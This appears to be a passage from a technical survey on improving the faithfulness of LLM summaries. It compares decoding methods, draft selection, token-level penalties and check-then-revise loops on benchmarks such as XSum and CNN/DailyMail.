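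On XSum, the context-aware version raised the factuality score of Llama 3 8B to 66.9, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. The difference was much smaller on CNN/DailyMail, where the scores were 97.2 and 94.6. Three experts rated 200 outputs per method, half of them news summaries. On a 5-point scale for faithfulness, they gave the token-aware version 4.31 and context-aware decoding 3.82. Fluency was about equal. The bonus itself adds less than 0.01% to the computation for each token.

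Zhang and colleagues give no results for ordinary decoding in these comparisons, so the improvement over normal use is unknown. The method also did badly when the source contradicted the model's memory. On such questions, Llama 3 8B was 32% to 35% accurate with the method's three versions and 58% accurate with context-aware decoding. A modest bonus may be too small to overcome a strong memory, and it gives no advantage if the remembered answer also appears in the source.

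Giving the bonus to the wrong words can also ruin the text. When Zhang and colleagues removed one of the two measures of relevance from the token-aware version, ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail fell from 35.8 to 4.5.

### Choosing among candidates

A model can also write several drafts, and software can keep the one with the best support. Let $r$ be the share of drafts with an error, $s$ the share of those that a detector catches, and $c$ the share of sound drafts that it passes. If the model keeps writing until a draft passes, and the drafts are independent, the share of accepted drafts that still contain an error is

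$$\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+(1-r)c}.$$

If $r$ is 10%, a detector with o3-mini-high's 81% catch rate and 87% pass rate on *FaithBench* reduces the error rate to 2.4%, and the model needs only 1.25 drafts on average. With a detector that guesses, the error rate stays at 10% however many drafts the model writes.

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real drafts aren't independent. Maynez and colleagues gained less than five percentage points by choosing among summaries from four systems that had all learned from the same faulty references.

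Choosing single sentences gives the software more options. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, work as follows:

1. A model writes 12 summaries of the same source.
2. Software splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates.
3. It scores each sentence for coverage of the source and for support, using the MiniCheck classifier, and measures how much the sentences overlap.
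4. It selects three sentences that score well without repeating each other, and puts them in the order of the source.

They tested this with BART on CNN/DailyMail and with Llama 3 8B on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. The table includes AlignScore because the selection did not use it.

| Model and collection | MiniCheck, before → after | AlignScore, before → after | ROUGE-1, before → after |
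|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 95.0 → 97.7 | 91.6 → 94.6 | 44.1 → 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Multi-News | 60.5 → 83.2 | 59.0 → 72.6 | 38.8 → 32.2 |

In 100 comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, people preferred the selected summary in 61 and the ordinary one in 26. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 compared with 4.03 out of 5) and slightly lower for coherence. Only one person judged each pair. The ordinary summaries apparently had no three-sentence limit, so part of the gain may come from the selected summaries leaving more out.

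The main drawback is the extra computation needed to write 12 summaries instead of one and score every sentence. Wang and colleagues point out that selection can't recover a fact missing from every draft. Moving sentences between drafts could also create new errors. For example, a supported sentence that begins with "He" might end up after a sentence about a different man.

Harary and colleagues apply the check to each word as the model writes. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that the source supports the unfinished text, including the candidate word. If $p$ is below 0.5, software adds a multiple of

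$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the word's score. This number is negative, so it acts as a penalty. In their example, the model was about to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", and the penalty led it to write "Nicky", the name in the source.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of supported sentences rose from 81.5% to 87.0% on XSum and from 87.9% to 90.8% on CNN/DailyMail. Writing took about 1.4 times as long. The classifier had an F1 of only 47.6 out of 100 at spotting unsupported text in ordinary machine-written summaries, so even a mediocre detector can help. This may be partly because a false alarm only lowers a word's score, and the model often has another good word to choose.

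### Checking and revising

The last approach is to let the model finish a draft, have a detector mark what the source doesn't support, and have the model rewrite those parts. A second check can then show whether the revision worked.

Lee and colleagues tested a simple form of this on short answers. Their software keeps an answer if its exact words occur in the passage. Otherwise, the model generates up to two replacements, using context-aware decoding and a similar method, and the software returns the first one that occurs in the passage. The software also rejects some replacements that repeat the model's answer without the passage. The table gives average scores for the six models and the number of tokens used relative to an ordinary prompt.

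| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| "Use only the passage" | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Both of these | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Check, then replace | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Only the last method clearly improved both scores. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding turned 12% of correct answers into errors. Checking first did this to only 4 of 24,639 correct answers, because most of them passed the check and stayed unchanged. A version that asked again with the stricter prompt scored 67.9 and 75.8. That version would also work with commercial models, which don't usually give users the token scores that the decoding methods need.

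Weaker detectors gave worse results. Lee and colleagues used several detectors to select answers to replace using context-aware decoding, with each detector selecting the same number. On passages with a swapped answer, word matching flagged 99.5% of the answers that came from memory, while an entailment classifier and the model's own judgment each flagged only about 55%. With those two detectors, the gain on these passages was 3.7 and 3.0 points instead of 5.9, and scores on ordinary passages fell slightly instead of rising. A weak detector therefore misses wrong answers and causes good ones to be replaced.

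Word matching doesn't work for summaries because it would reject correct paraphrases. It also accepts a wrong name if that name appears in the passage.

The results for revising summaries are less encouraging. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, FactEdit, a program that edits finished summaries, left BART's faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail almost unchanged (AlignScore went from 91.6 to 91.5). When Liu and colleagues asked current models to correct themselves, human summaries were still more faithful. Seethakantha and colleagues used a loop of detection and revision to produce training data for clinical summaries, but the gains they measured came from the model trained on that data.

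As with training, a revision can look better than it is if the same detector both guides and scores it. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), a paper on rewriting personal documents, reports that prompt rules and fixed checks cut detected errors by 95%, from 62 to 3. But 55 of the 62 were of a type that is automatically counted as zero when the checks are on. The other errors fell from seven to three.

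### Which errors each approach can fix

| Approach | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and temperature | Some additions from memory | Mistakes the model makes despite the instruction | Any model, at almost no cost |
| Changing word scores | Remembered facts that replace the source's | Source words joined in the wrong way | Access to token scores, and often a second run without the source |
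| Choosing among candidates | Errors that appear in only some drafts | Errors that appear in every draft | Several drafts and a detector |
| Checking and revising | Additions and contradictions that the detector catches | Everything the detector passes | A detector and at least one rewrite |

Changing word scores would do little to fix the summary that limited the Nigerian president's fight against corruption to the northeast, because nearly every word in it came from the article. A detector that compares the whole claim with the article could catch the error.

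Missing conditions are a problem for all four. Suppose a lease lets a tenant leave with two months' notice, but another clause rules this out during the first year. If the summary reads, "The tenant may leave with two months' notice," every word comes from the lease, and a detector that looks for a supporting sentence will find one. To catch the error, a checker must also list the conditions in the lease and check whether the summary keeps those that limit its claims.

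That is harder, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the source. The LLM judges that Fox and colleagues describe were much worse at spotting missing content than added content. It may be easier to take each claim in the summary and look for every passage in the source that limits it. For the claim about the notice period, this would lead to the clause about the first year.
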